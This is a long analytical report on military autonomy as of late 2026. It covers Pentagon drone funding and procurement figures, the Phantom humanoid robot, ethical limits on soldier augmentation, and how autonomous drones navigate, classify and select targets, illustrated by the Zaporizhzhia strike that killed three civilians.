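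Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. Led by a four-star officer, it is to handle the buying and use of uncrewed systems for all the services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command in place by 1 October 2027 but first needs legislation from Congress. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for it. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already included a similar command in its draft of the annual defence policy bill in June, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*.

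A single four-star commander could settle the kind of turf dispute that slowed Replicator, but could do little about the supply of batteries. Mark Cancian, an analyst at CSIS, doubts the arrangement will be tidy, because "drone" covers everything from a $500 quadcopter to a $150 million naval surveillance aircraft, and the services use these aircraft for different jobs.

### What Congress has approved

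The administration put about $1 billion of its 2027 request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group into the regular defence budget. It put the other $53.6 billion into a separate $350 billion defence package, which it hoped Congress would pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority.

In October, Hegseth told an army conference that he wanted about $50 billion for autonomous systems. This was almost certainly the same $53.6 billion, which he had rounded down. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* places the $53.6 billion inside the reconciliation package, where Hegseth's $50 billion also belongs. The Indian news agency IANS described the two sums as separate, which would bring the total to more than $100 billion.

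The budget lists the $53.6 billion under "Drone Dominance", which is also the name of the much smaller competition programme. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* divides the total into five parts. Buying uncrewed systems accounts for $16.9 billion, less than a third. Another $14.4 billion would go to defences against drones, $13.5 billion to supplying forces under attack, $4.5 billion to software that lets machines work together, and $4.3 billion to staff and institutions.

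| Money | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | In the 2026 budget |
| Drone Dominance competitions | About $1.1 billion over two years | Congress has provided the money and the Pentagon is placing orders |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, regular budget for fiscal 2027 | $1 billion requested | In committee bills that neither chamber has passed |
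| "Drone Dominance" budget heading, fiscal 2027 | $53.6 billion requested | Not approved |

By early December 2026, Congress had committed very little money to the group. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill in June with $1 billion for the group and called the plan to rely on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate's version, which came in November, would give the group an additional $3 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If that is added to the original $1 billion, the group would have about $4 billion, or 7% of what the White House wanted.

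The larger package looked unlikely to pass. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said in November that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to a Breaking Defense report reposted on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page. Coons opposes the package, but Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* also said it had apparently reached a dead end. The Pentagon was funded by a stopgap bill due to expire on 11 December, and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers on 3 January. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that if the money doesn't come, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap drones.

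Hegseth calls his $50 billion a one-time investment. That makes some sense for machine tools and new factories, which a country buys once, but much less for drones that crews use up in weeks and replace with a new model in months. Senate appropriators object for a more practical reason. Their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* reports that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. A supplier deciding whether to build a motor factory needs to know that orders will still be coming in five years.

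### How many drones is Drone Dominance buying?

West and Metz told the Senate in February that they meant to buy more than 200,000 drones through the competition programme by January 2028. Reports of the programme's launch in December 2025 gave a higher total, about 340,000 over two years for $1 billion.

Both numbers could come from the same plan. The first round was for 30,000 drones and the second for 60,000. According to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, orders should grow to 150,000 a round, presumably in the fourth and last. A third round of 100,000 would bring the total to 340,000, which may explain the higher figure.

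How many drones the Pentagon can buy with its $1.1 billion depends on the price. It expected to pay about $150 million for the first 30,000, or $5,000 each. Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions* puts the second round at $300 million, which buys 60,000 drones at the same price. The remaining $650 million would buy another 130,000 at $5,000 each, for a total of 220,000, consistent with the figure of "more than 200,000". To reach 340,000, the Pentagon would have to buy the last 250,000 for an average of $2,600, about half the earlier price.

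Officials say they ordered 30,000 drones in the first round, but the tracker showed 22,320 in August. The Pentagon had promised extra orders to firms that delivered early, and it gave one for 2,000 drones to Neros Technologies, a Californian company that finished in July. The Pentagon may have been holding back the rest of the 30,000 for more such orders, though no official has said so.

The second-round figures are more consistent. The winner in each of the two categories was to receive an order for 8,000 drones, and the runner-up an order for 7,000. If orders keep falling by 1,000 per place, the top five in each category would receive orders for 30,000 drones, or 60,000 across both categories. Neros came first in one category and third in the other, so it should receive orders for 8,000 plus 6,000 drones. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026)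 reports the same total, 14,000.

Hegseth's own figure is harder to account for. In October he spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions later. The two rounds total 90,000 on paper. He may have meant the fiscal year that had just begun and counted orders instead of deliveries, but even then he would need a big third round on schedule to reach hundreds of thousands.

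### Why the price should fall, and by how much

Manufacturers usually get cheaper at making a thing as they make more of it. Workers get faster, engineers remove awkward steps and fewer units end up as scrap. In 1936, the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that in aircraft factories the saving followed a regular pattern: each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed for one fell by roughly the same percentage. The usual formula for this learning curve is

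unit cost = first-unit cost × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of units built so far, including the latest, and b measures how quickly the cost falls as n grows. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

If a drone costs $5,000 and the army wants it for $2,000, the cost must fall to 40% of its current level. Each doubling of total output multiplies the cost by 0.8, so this takes log 0.4 ÷ log 0.8, or about 4.1 doublings. Total output must therefore grow to 2^4.1, or about 17 times what it has been so far. A company that has built 30,000 drones would reach $2,000 once it had built a little over 500,000 in total. The Pentagon's target of about $3,000 would take only 2.3 doublings, or about five times the output so far.

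The answer depends heavily on the assumed 20% saving. If each doubling saves only 10%, the fall to $2,000 takes 8.7 doublings, and cumulative output has to grow about 415-fold. The company that has already built 30,000 drones would have to reach a total of more than 12 million.

Drone Dominance also divides production experience among many companies. Eleven shared the first round and nine the second, and each learns mostly from its own production line. When UDD lost its place, the programme lost whatever the company's workers had learned from building 2,000 drones. The Pentagon plans to cut the number of winners to between three and five by the last round, which should help but would leave the programme dependent on fewer designs.

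Assembly is only part of a drone's cost, and a drone firm relies on its supplier's production experience to make motors cheaper. Chinese motor makers have already doubled their cumulative output many times, while their American competitors are near the start, so the ban on Chinese parts moves the programme back to an earlier, more expensive point on the learning curve. The Pentagon is paying to help American suppliers catch up, which they may do in the long run.

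The price has shown little sign of falling so far, since both rounds work out at $5,000 a drone. This is weak evidence against the curve, because the $300 million figure predates the competition and officials have since described the second-round drones as cheaper. Those drones also fly further and contain fewer foreign parts, so the product would have improved even if the price had not changed.

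### Ukraine, Russia and China

American output is tiny compared with that of Ukraine and Russia. The first-round firms delivered about 2,500 drones a month between March and August. Roblin says that Ukraine and Russia build "many millions" of first-person-view drones a year, using cheap Chinese components.

More exact numbers mostly come from people with a reason to exaggerate. President Zelensky said in October 2024 that Ukrainian factories could make four million drones a year, which is a claim about capacity rather than actual production. President Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Neither claim has independent confirmation, and both are now old. One Ukrainian company, Grim Tech, claims to deliver as many as 350,000 drones a month. That is over four million a year, as much as Zelensky claimed for the whole country two years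 earlier. Output has grown quickly and the claim might be true of a very good month, but it needs better evidence than the company's word. Even a tenth of that number would be more than ten times the combined output of all the first-round American firms.

The Chinese government doesn't publish how many attack drones its forces buy, so any ranking of China as a military producer is guesswork. Its importance as a supplier is clearer, because its commercial factories provide motors, batteries and electronics to both sides in Ukraine. China could keep these parts for its own forces if it went to war.

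These totals also include very different machines. Most of the Ukrainian and Russian drones are small, have a range of a few kilometres to a few tens of kilometres and need a pilot for the whole flight. Neros says that its competition drone, the Archer AI, has last-mile autonomy. A price of $5,000 is high for a drone without that ability, but perhaps reasonable for one that still hits its target when the enemy is jamming the link. Testing is needed to show how often it does so.

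### The combat jet order

The US Air Force is also buying semi-autonomous jets to fly beside its crewed fighters. Few details of the order are available. Newsinfo.ru's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*, a Russian-language news article and a weak source for American contracts, reports that General Atomics and Anduril have production contracts for their FQ-42 and FQ-44 aircraft. It also reports a plan for at least 500 jets by 2032 and about 1,000 later.

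At the Air Force's target of roughly $30 million each, 500 jets would cost $15 billion, enough to buy three million drones at $5,000 each. This comparison understates the jets' value, since they can fly hundreds of kilometres, carry missiles and return to base. But a commander who loses 50 small drones in a morning can ask for more, while losing 50 jets would eliminate a tenth of the planned fleet.

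Even a small production run can lower unit costs, because the learning curve depends on how many times total output doubles. Going from the 10th jet to the 160th takes four doublings, the same as going from 30,000 drones to 480,000. The Air Force gives up part of this saving by splitting the order between two manufacturers, in return for competition and a second source if one design fails. It has also separated the software from the airframe, and six companies are working on the programs that fly the jets.

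Congress hasn't settled the jets' funding either. In June the House Armed Services Committee voted to cut nearly $137 million from the programme's research budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. In November the House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill.

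## Humanoid robots and augmented soldiers

Small drones and robot jets take over work that armies used to give to shells, missiles and aircraft. A few companies also want to mass-produce humanoid robot infantry that can walk through a door and pick up a rifle. Several defence ministries have instead studied improving their existing soldiers with drugs, implants or powered clothing. Either approach would produce enhanced fighters, but only the robot fighters could be mass-produced.

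### The Phantom MK-1

The best-known humanoid soldier is the Phantom MK-1, which the San Francisco start-up Foundation Future Industries unveiled in October 2025. According to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*, it stands 5 feet 9 inches tall, weighs 80 kg, walks at 1.7 metres per second and costs about $150,000. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, helps turn instructions into movements, and an operator can also steer the robot remotely. Foundation has listed the payload on its website as both 40 kg and 20 kg, and press accounts use the lower figure.

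Foundation's $24 million in military funding is also weak evidence that the Pentagon has chosen its robot soldier. In April 2026, Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* presented the sum as a contract the company had just won. It covers several research agreements with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, none of which is an order for robots. IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal* reports that Foundation inherited several of the contracts when it bought Boardwalk Robotics, a Florida firm whose robot Alex became the basis for the MK-1. Others came through a research partner, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC).

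Eric Trump, the president's son, is an investor in the company and its chief strategy adviser. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called the contracts "corruption in plain sight". Eric Trump's spokesperson says he has no part in contract negotiations.

### 40,000 a year or 50,000 in all?

Press reports differ on Foundation's production target. TechCentral.ie's *US army eyes rollout of robots with human-like capabilities* (2025) gives it as 50,000 robots for the US military by 2027. Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, which summarises a BBC report, gives it as at least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027.

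Both figures probably come from the same plan. The Next Web lists targets of 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027. If the last number is a running total, the company would have to build about 40,000 in 2027, which matches the BBC's annual figure. Annual output would then be a thousand times higher in 2027 than in 2025. The Next Web reports a 250-fold increase in two years, but that covers only the rise from 40 to 10,000.

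Actual output is tiny by comparison. Foundation does not appear to have published a count of finished robots, and its only known deliveries to a military are two robots sent to Ukraine. Humanoid.guide's trade directory entry, *Phantom MK1*, lists the model as a prototype. The company presented its successor, the MK-2, in November 2026 and plans to begin early production at the start of 2027, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). It has therefore almost certainly missed the 2026 target of 10,000. To have 50,000 by the end of 2027, it would need to build about 137 a day throughout the year.

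Foundation doesn't have the money for that. The Next Web puts its total funding at roughly $21 million, enough to build 140 robots at $150,000 each if it spent the money on nothing else. The company missed payroll on 30 October 2026. Mint's *After missing salary, employees at Indian-origin CEO's robotic soldier startup* reports that a South Korean conglomerate, Base Group, was preparing to invest $150 million, and that chief executive Sankaet Pathak told staff the problem was timing. That investment would pay for 1,000 robots at the current cost.

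The company's price forecast is easier to believe. It expects a robot to cost less than $20,000 once it has made 500,000, according to bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*. Total output would have to double 13.6 times to go from 40 robots to 500,000, and the price would fall from $150,000 to $20,000 if each doubling cut it by about 14%. Aircraft factories have achieved larger savings per doubling. But buyers would have to pay higher prices for the first few hundred thousand robots, and no army has ordered any.

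Foundation has given investors inaccurate information before. In 2024, CNBC found that the company had claimed in its fundraising material that General Motors had promised to invest and had placed a $300 million order. General Motors denied both claims, and Foundation co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former US marine, confirmed the denial and said he was embarrassed.

### Two robots in Ukraine

Foundation delivered two MK-1s to Ukraine in February 2026. Levytska (2026), citing *Time* magazine, reports in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* that their first job was to support reconnaissance at the front. In later accounts, RBC-Ukraine says the robots mainly carried ammunition and supplies to positions under fire, while InternetUA describes the trial as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance.

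Pathak said the trial showed the robots' potential for such work. Neither Foundation nor the Ukrainian government seems to have published results that would let outsiders check this, such as how many trips the robots attempted, how far they walked, how often they fell, or how often an operator had to take over. It is also unclear how the robots were powered, which matters because a robot on a power cable could hardly have carried ammunition to a position under fire. The BBC was told that the MK-1 has no battery, but Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* says the robot's battery life is too short, and Foundation's website mentions batteries in the torso. The company may have built more than one version.

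Accounts also differ on the use of weapons. Pathak told the BBC that weaponisation was part of the testing in Ukraine, whereas in the American work the robot handles weapons but does not fire them. The Next Web reports that the two robots performed support tasks and that no humanoid has ever fired a weapon in a conflict.

The unflattering results are the most believable, because a company has little reason to invent them. The trial showed that the robots needed stronger joints, longer endurance and the ability to get up by themselves after a fall. The MK-1 was also not waterproof. Foundation says its MK-2, which has not entered production, resists rain and dust and can carry 91 kg, more than four times as much as the MK-1.

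Demonstrations elsewhere have been modest. Foundation showed the BBC an MK-1 that walked, moved children's blocks and kept its balance when someone pushed it. After another demonstration at *Newsweek*'s offices, Miller (2025) reported in *Ultimate Warrior?* that there was "still a ways to go". A company video from May 2026 shows a Phantom loading a mortar, but Duncan (2026) notes in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that it moves gingerly. None of these demonstrations shows how the robot copes with mud.

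### Why build a soldier in human shape?

Buildings, vehicles, tools and rifles are designed for people, so a robot with legs and hands could in principle use all of them, and an army would not need a special weapon or vehicle for it. LeBlanc wants a humanoid that can fire any weapon a human can. He also thinks humanoids could reach bunkers and low shelters that flying drones can't enter. The company plans trials in which its robots help US marines get through doors.

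An army that needs to move boxes across a field can buy a cart, and one that needs to watch a road can buy a drone. A humanoid robot is worth its price only if it can do many such jobs reasonably well, or do a job inside a building that no other machine can. Current humanoids meet neither condition. Dean Fankhauser of the robotics firm Robozaps told the BBC that commercial humanoids can barely manage warehouse packing, much less open doors reliably or fight on difficult ground.

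LeBlanc argues that there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". If a robot can carry ammunition across a road under fire, sending a nineteen-year-old instead is hard to defend. But a tracked cart that makes the same trip saves the same life, so the argument supports robots in general, not humanoid ones in particular. Critics such as Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reply that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start. A trial in Ukraine can't settle this disagreement, because it can't show whether robots that spare soldiers in one war would also lead to more wars.

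Foundation makes two weaker claims. One is that a robot with a human heat signature could confuse the enemy, but a heated dummy would do that for far less than $150,000. The other, reported in Digi24's *Ucraina testează un robot care să fie trimis pe front*, is that if both sides had humanoids in large numbers, neither would have a tactical advantage, and the result would resemble nuclear deterrence. But nuclear weapons deter because nobody can accept the losses they would cause, whereas robot soldiers are attractive because their owners can accept losing them.

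### Balance, power and hands

A four-wheeled cart stays upright when its computer crashes, but a humanoid has to keep its centre of mass above two small feet, and as it walks it constantly starts to fall and catches itself. Mud, rubble, rifle recoil and heavy loads all make balancing harder. A 20 kg load on an 80 kg robot raises the total weight by a quarter and shifts the centre of mass. When the robot falls, 80 kg of metal lands on whatever is beneath it. Prahlad Vadakkepat, a roboticist at the National University of Singapore, points out that a person who falls beside a baby knows how to land without hurting it, and asks whether a humanoid could do the same.

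Legs also need many moving parts. The MK-1 has about 20 motors. If each has a 99% chance of lasting a mission, and they fail independently, the chance that all 20 last the mission is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The designers could build in some tolerance for a failed motor, but losing a knee impairs a legged robot more than losing a wheel impairs a six-wheeled one.

Energy is a problem for every humanoid maker. The MK-2 is supposed to run for about six hours. If it uses an average of 500 watts for walking, computing and holding itself up, six hours would take 3 kilowatt-hours, and a battery storing about 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram would weigh 15 kg. A bigger battery makes the robot heavier, so it uses more power. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at IHMC, called six hours "very impressive" if Foundation can deliver it. IHMC is Foundation's research partner, so he is not fully independent,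 but that makes his doubts more persuasive. He told the BBC that these systems can't yet deal with open-ended uncertainty, such as jumping through a window into an unfamiliar building and landing on uneven ground. He also said that human soldiers can beat them by doing something unusual.

The MK-1's hands don't yet have the strength or dexterity for demanding work. Foundation says its new control software can learn a task from as few as 60 human demonstrations, but soldiers need the robot to perform that task reliably with cold, wet equipment.

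Concrete and earth block radio signals, so an operator may lose contact with a humanoid as it enters a bunker, the kind of place where it is supposed to be most useful. Foundation promises that a person will make every lethal decision, which means the robot can't shoot once it loses the link. A cable could maintain contact, but it could also catch on obstacles such as doors. The company also wants to reduce its reliance on remote operation over time, which will make the promise harder to keep. Press reports often say that Pentagon rules require a human to approve each attack, but the department's directive on autonomous weapons has a looser requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

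### Wheels and tracks already do much of the work

Ukraine's ground robots mostly have wheels or tracks. *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (eWeek, 2026) reports that they carried out more than 7,000 operations in January 2026, mostly supply runs, the same job that Foundation gave its two humanoids. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make such machines. The German firm ARX Robotics is expanding production to 1,800 a year at a new British factory. Foundation says it will build more than 20 times as many robots in 2027, but ARX already has a product on the production line.

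Legs do not clearly give robots an advantage on stairs. Two decades ago, the makers of TALON, the small tracked robot on which the US Army based its armed SWORDS machines, advertised that it could climb stairs and cross sand and snow, according to Strange Horizons. This is a manufacturer's claim, though TALON had already been used for bomb disposal for years. Four-legged robots can climb stairs too, and they are much harder to knock over than two-legged ones.

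A humanoid would still be better at climbing a ladder or driving an unmodified truck. Armies may eventually want a few for such work, just as they buy small numbers of expensive bomb-disposal robots. But one MK-1 costs $150,000, as much as 30 of the Pentagon's competition drones, which is too much for commanders to treat it as expendable. China has shown a humanoid that copies its operator's movements, but France 24 established that the viral videos of a Chinese humanoid army were AI-generated.

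### Which human enhancements exist

Armies have long altered their soldiers' bodies. Germany, Britain and the United States all gave troops amphetamines in the Second World War. *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (2019), a study by Peter Emanuel and colleagues published by the US Army's chemical and biological research centre, considered four technologies feasible by 2050: enhanced eyes, enhanced hearing, muscles controlled by a web of light-emitting sensors, and implants that pass data to and from the brain. Emanuel and his colleagues thought only the brain implants would be revolutionary, because soldiers could use them to communicate directly with machines and with one another.

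*Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* (2021), a joint paper by the British and German defence ministries, takes a broader view that includes sleep, nutrition and wearable sensors. It warns that an army that neglects these basics cannot make up for it with augmentation. The table shows how far the main proposals have come.

| Enhancement | Status | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulant drugs | Armies have used them for decades | They wear off, though side effects can last |
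| Laser eye surgery | Routine in the US forces | No |
| Light exosuits for lifting | Army trials | The soldier takes the suit off |
| Brain implants | Trials with paralysed patients | Surgeons can remove some, at a risk |
| Light-controlled muscles | Animal experiments | Doubtful, since the method alters cells |
| Brain-to-brain communication | Crude laboratory demonstrations | Unknown |

The table omits powered armour because the best-known attempt failed. US Special Operations Command started work on an "Iron Man" suit called TALOS in 2013 and gave up in 2019 after concluding that the prototype was unsuitable for close combat. Power was one of the difficulties, as it is for humanoid robots. The Army has since tried a simpler design that is much more likely to work, a three-pound elastic suit that takes some of the strain off a soldier's back.

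In 2019, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded six teams to develop nonsurgical brain interfaces for healthy troops. No army is known to have fielded such an interface. John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, claimed in 2020 that China had tested soldiers in the hope of biologically enhancing their capabilities, but he published no evidence.

### Consent, reversal and command

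A soldier can't refuse a superior as easily as a patient can refuse a doctor. In the 1991 Gulf War, American regulators let the Pentagon give troops pyridostigmine bromide, a pill meant to protect them from nerve gas, without the informed consent normally required for experimental use. Scientists still disagree about whether the pill contributed to the chronic illness many veterans reported. In the early 2000s, US Air Force pilots did sign consent forms for stimulants, but a commander could ground a pilot who declined.

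In its 2020 opinion on the augmented soldier, the French defence ministry's ethics committee allowed research but ruled out enhancements that would weaken a soldier's control over the use of force, interfere with free will or obstruct a return to civilian life. It also opposed genetic modification for eugenic purposes and asked the forces to consider consent and reversibility. Florence Parly, then defence minister, said France had no plans for invasive enhancement but wanted to be ready in case other countries went ahead.

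The American study leaves most of these matters to future legal and ethical frameworks and calls for research into long-term safety before anyone fields the technology. It also recommends countering the dystopian picture of cyborgs in films, which seems premature when nobody has the safety data. It lists faster information flow and less confusion in battle as possible benefits of brain links. They might bring these benefits, but sending data straight into a soldier's brain would also make it harder for that soldier to stop and question an officer's order.

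"Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm", a British and German defence paper, discusses consent and the ethical risks but argues that governments should not leave the decision to ethicists or public opinion. It suggests there may be a duty to augment people when it protects them. NATO's 2024 strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement is more cautious and includes informed consent and human agency among its principles.

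The French limit on interfering with free will makes military as well as moral sense. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and commanders rely on them to notice when an order no longer fits the situation. A drug that made troops more compliant could therefore make them less reliable in battle.

It can also be very hard to tell how an enhancement has affected a soldier's actions. In April 2002, an American F-16 pilot over Afghanistan bombed Canadian soldiers on a training exercise and killed four of them, after a controller had told him to hold fire. He said he believed he was under attack. He had taken dextroamphetamine, which the Air Force issued for long flights. His lawyers argued that the drug had affected his judgement, but the Air Force rejected this. Investigators could not test whether he would have acted differently without it, whereas they can rerun a drone's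 software with one setting changed.

### People can't be copied or updated

A software update can reach a whole fleet of robots in a day, but each soldier needs a separate operation to receive an implant. If surgeons could operate on 60 soldiers a day, fitting 10,000 would take 167 working days, plus recovery time. A serious complication in 1% of operations would injure 100 soldiers before they saw combat. Soldiers would also respond differently to augmentation. A stimulant dose that keeps one person alert can make another jittery, and a brain interface has to adapt to each new user's signals. Each soldier also has to learn to use the interface individually.

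Implants are harder still to update, because a company can change the software but replacing the hardware means another operation. The manufacturer may also fail. Second Sight, an American company, fitted more than 350 blind people with retinal implants, then stopped supporting them around 2020 when it ran short of money. Some patients were left with obsolete electronics in their eyes. An army can scrap its Phantom robots if their maker, Foundation, fails, but soldiers could be left with unsupported implants in their bodies.

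Human variety gives an army some protection against common-mode failure, but the army would lose part of that protection if it gave every soldier the same implant.

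## How an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a target

An autonomous drone's targeting program does six jobs in order. It gets the drone to the right area, picks objects out of the camera's view, classifies them, chooses one, tracks it, and then attacks or breaks off. Each job relies on the one before, so small error rates add up. If a drone does each job correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets through the whole sequence correctly only 74% of the time. Two identical drones with the same view of a distant vehicle will agree about what it is because they run the same program, whereas two soldiers with the same implant can still disagree.

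The best-documented example is a Russian drone strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

About six small drones flew into the city that day without transmitting radio signals. They were Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing aircraft that Russia builds in large numbers. In the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that human operators had programmed one of them to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software picked the exact target, most likely the station's propane tanks.

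The drone failed to get round a building near the station and never reached the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. It hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died of their injuries.

People sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and software probably selected the tanks as the target. The drone then flew into a wall, killing these three people. The evidence doesn't show that a computer decided to kill them. The fatal error was in the flying, and human pilots make the same kind of error.

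Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her claim is limited to Russian drones and civilian deaths. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

Air-defence commanders first suspected autonomous targeting because the drones carried small Nvidia computers and had no antennas. A missing antenna proves little by itself, since a drone can follow a programmed route without a radio link. *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, Antena 3's Romanian version of Kramer's article, makes this point and adds that such a drone wouldn't need the Nvidia computer. However, a drone following a programmed route would still need a computer if it navigated by camera.

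The computer's contents are better evidence. It was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they found terrain images on it and code listing the types of object the drone was to attack. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage in the newspaper's photographs came from two drones other than the one that killed the three civilians. The evidence is therefore good that Russia was testing autonomous targeting in the city, but somewhat weaker for the drone that killed the civilians.

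### Finding the way without satellites

A drone that can't rely on satellite navigation can work out where it is and which way to turn by comparing its camera's view with pictures of the route that its operators loaded before launch. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching images of the ground in the 1980s. The terrain images in the Zaporizhzhia drone likewise let it follow landmarks towards the petrol station.

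The method works badly when the ground no longer looks like the pictures. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that it can be unreliable where fighting has changed the terrain. Snow or burnt woodland could presumably cause the same problem. Later steps can't easily correct the error. A drone that arrives one street away will search the wrong street, and it may well find something there that matches its target description.

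### From pixels to a label

When the weapon nears its destination, its program starts searching for objects. Detection picks out patches of each camera image that might contain an object, though it may miss a van under a tree or include a shadow. Classification then gives each patch a score for every category the program has learned, perhaps 0.9 for "truck" and 0.05 for "bus".

Developers train the classifier on thousands of example images, and it derives its own rules from them. Kramer explains that this helps it cope with unforeseen situations, but nobody can fully predict what it will do. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone was trained in virtual reality. A simulator can supply any number of propane tanks from any angle, but real tanks may be rusty, freshly painted or half hidden by a fence.

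Some targets are much easier to recognise than others. Calibre Defence thinks software can recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers quite well, because little else looks like them. But both armies in Ukraine move many of their soldiers in ordinary civilian vehicles. A drone could hardly tell a van used by the army from one used by civilians unless its camera caught uniformed soldiers climbing in.

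### Ten tanks among 5,000 other objects

Even when the targets are tanks, most of the detections from a classifier that sounds accurate can be wrong. Suppose a program finds 95% of the tanks in an area and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If the area contains 10 tanks and 5,000 other objects, such as cars, tractors and sheds, the program will flag on average 9.5 tanks and 50 other objects. Only about 16% of its detections (9.5 ÷ 59.5) will be tanks, so a drone that attacked one of them at random would hit something else about five times in six.

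The result depends mostly on how many other objects there are and how often the program mistakes one for a tank.

| Situation | Tanks flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of detections that are tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tanks, 5,000 other objects | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
| The same area, but the program finds every tank | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| The same area, but it wrongly flags only 0.1% of other objects | 9.5 | 5 | 66% |
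| 1 tank, 5,000 other objects | 0.95 | 50 | 2% |
| Test range with 10 tanks, 20 other objects | 9.5 | 0.2 | 98% |

The program looks superb on the test range because there is little there to mistake for a tank. Watching a drone pick out tanks in a bare field shows how well it finds them, but almost nothing about how often it would attack a tractor. In the fourth row, after most of the tanks have left, the same program in the same area is wrong 98% of the time.

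A program is more likely to identify a tank correctly if it checks each object twice, but errors in the two checks are far from independent in practice. A tractor that resembles a tank in one image usually still resembles one a second later, and the next drone with the same software will also mistake it for a tank. If the errors were independent, the program would mistake only one in 10,000 other objects for a tank both times, and about 95% of the objects it flagged twice would be tanks. Commanders can often reduce mistakes more by sending drones only to places where scouts have just seen tanks and little else, but then people are doing much of the selecting.

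### Choosing, tracking and breaking off

When several objects pass the classifier, the program needs a rule for picking one. It might take the highest score, the nearest object or the type its developers ranked first. This step makes the weapon autonomous. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, said in mid-2026 that this kind of target selection was still in early combat testing on both sides, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*. The program can choose the wrong target even if it classifies every object correctly. For example, a program that ranks trucks above cars will attack a truck carrying refugees rather than a car carrying officers.

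Tracking follows the chosen object from one image to the next and turns its position into steering commands. Smoke can interrupt it, and the tracker can switch to a passing vehicle by mistake. On ordinary Molniyas, tracking is nearly all the software does. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that after the operator marks a target, the program follows a moving patch that contrasts with its background. It doesn't classify the patch as a tank or a bus. This method is cheap, and it works fairly well because a person has already looked at the target.

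In the last seconds, the drone's program has to check whether the target is still there, whether the path is clear and whether anyone has walked into view, and it needs a rule for whether to attack or break off in each case. A human pilot can turn away if a child unexpectedly runs towards a car, but software breaks off only in situations that its sensors can detect and that its developers planned for or its training happened to cover. Officials who described the Zaporizhzhia drone's code mentioned types of target but no rule for breaking off.

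A one-way drone that does not strike a target still needs somewhere harmless to come down, because it carries explosives and has limited power. Some of the drones Russia tested in Zaporizhzhia did not detonate on impact, which suggests that a failed attack can also leave a live warhead in the street.

### Had people already chosen the target?

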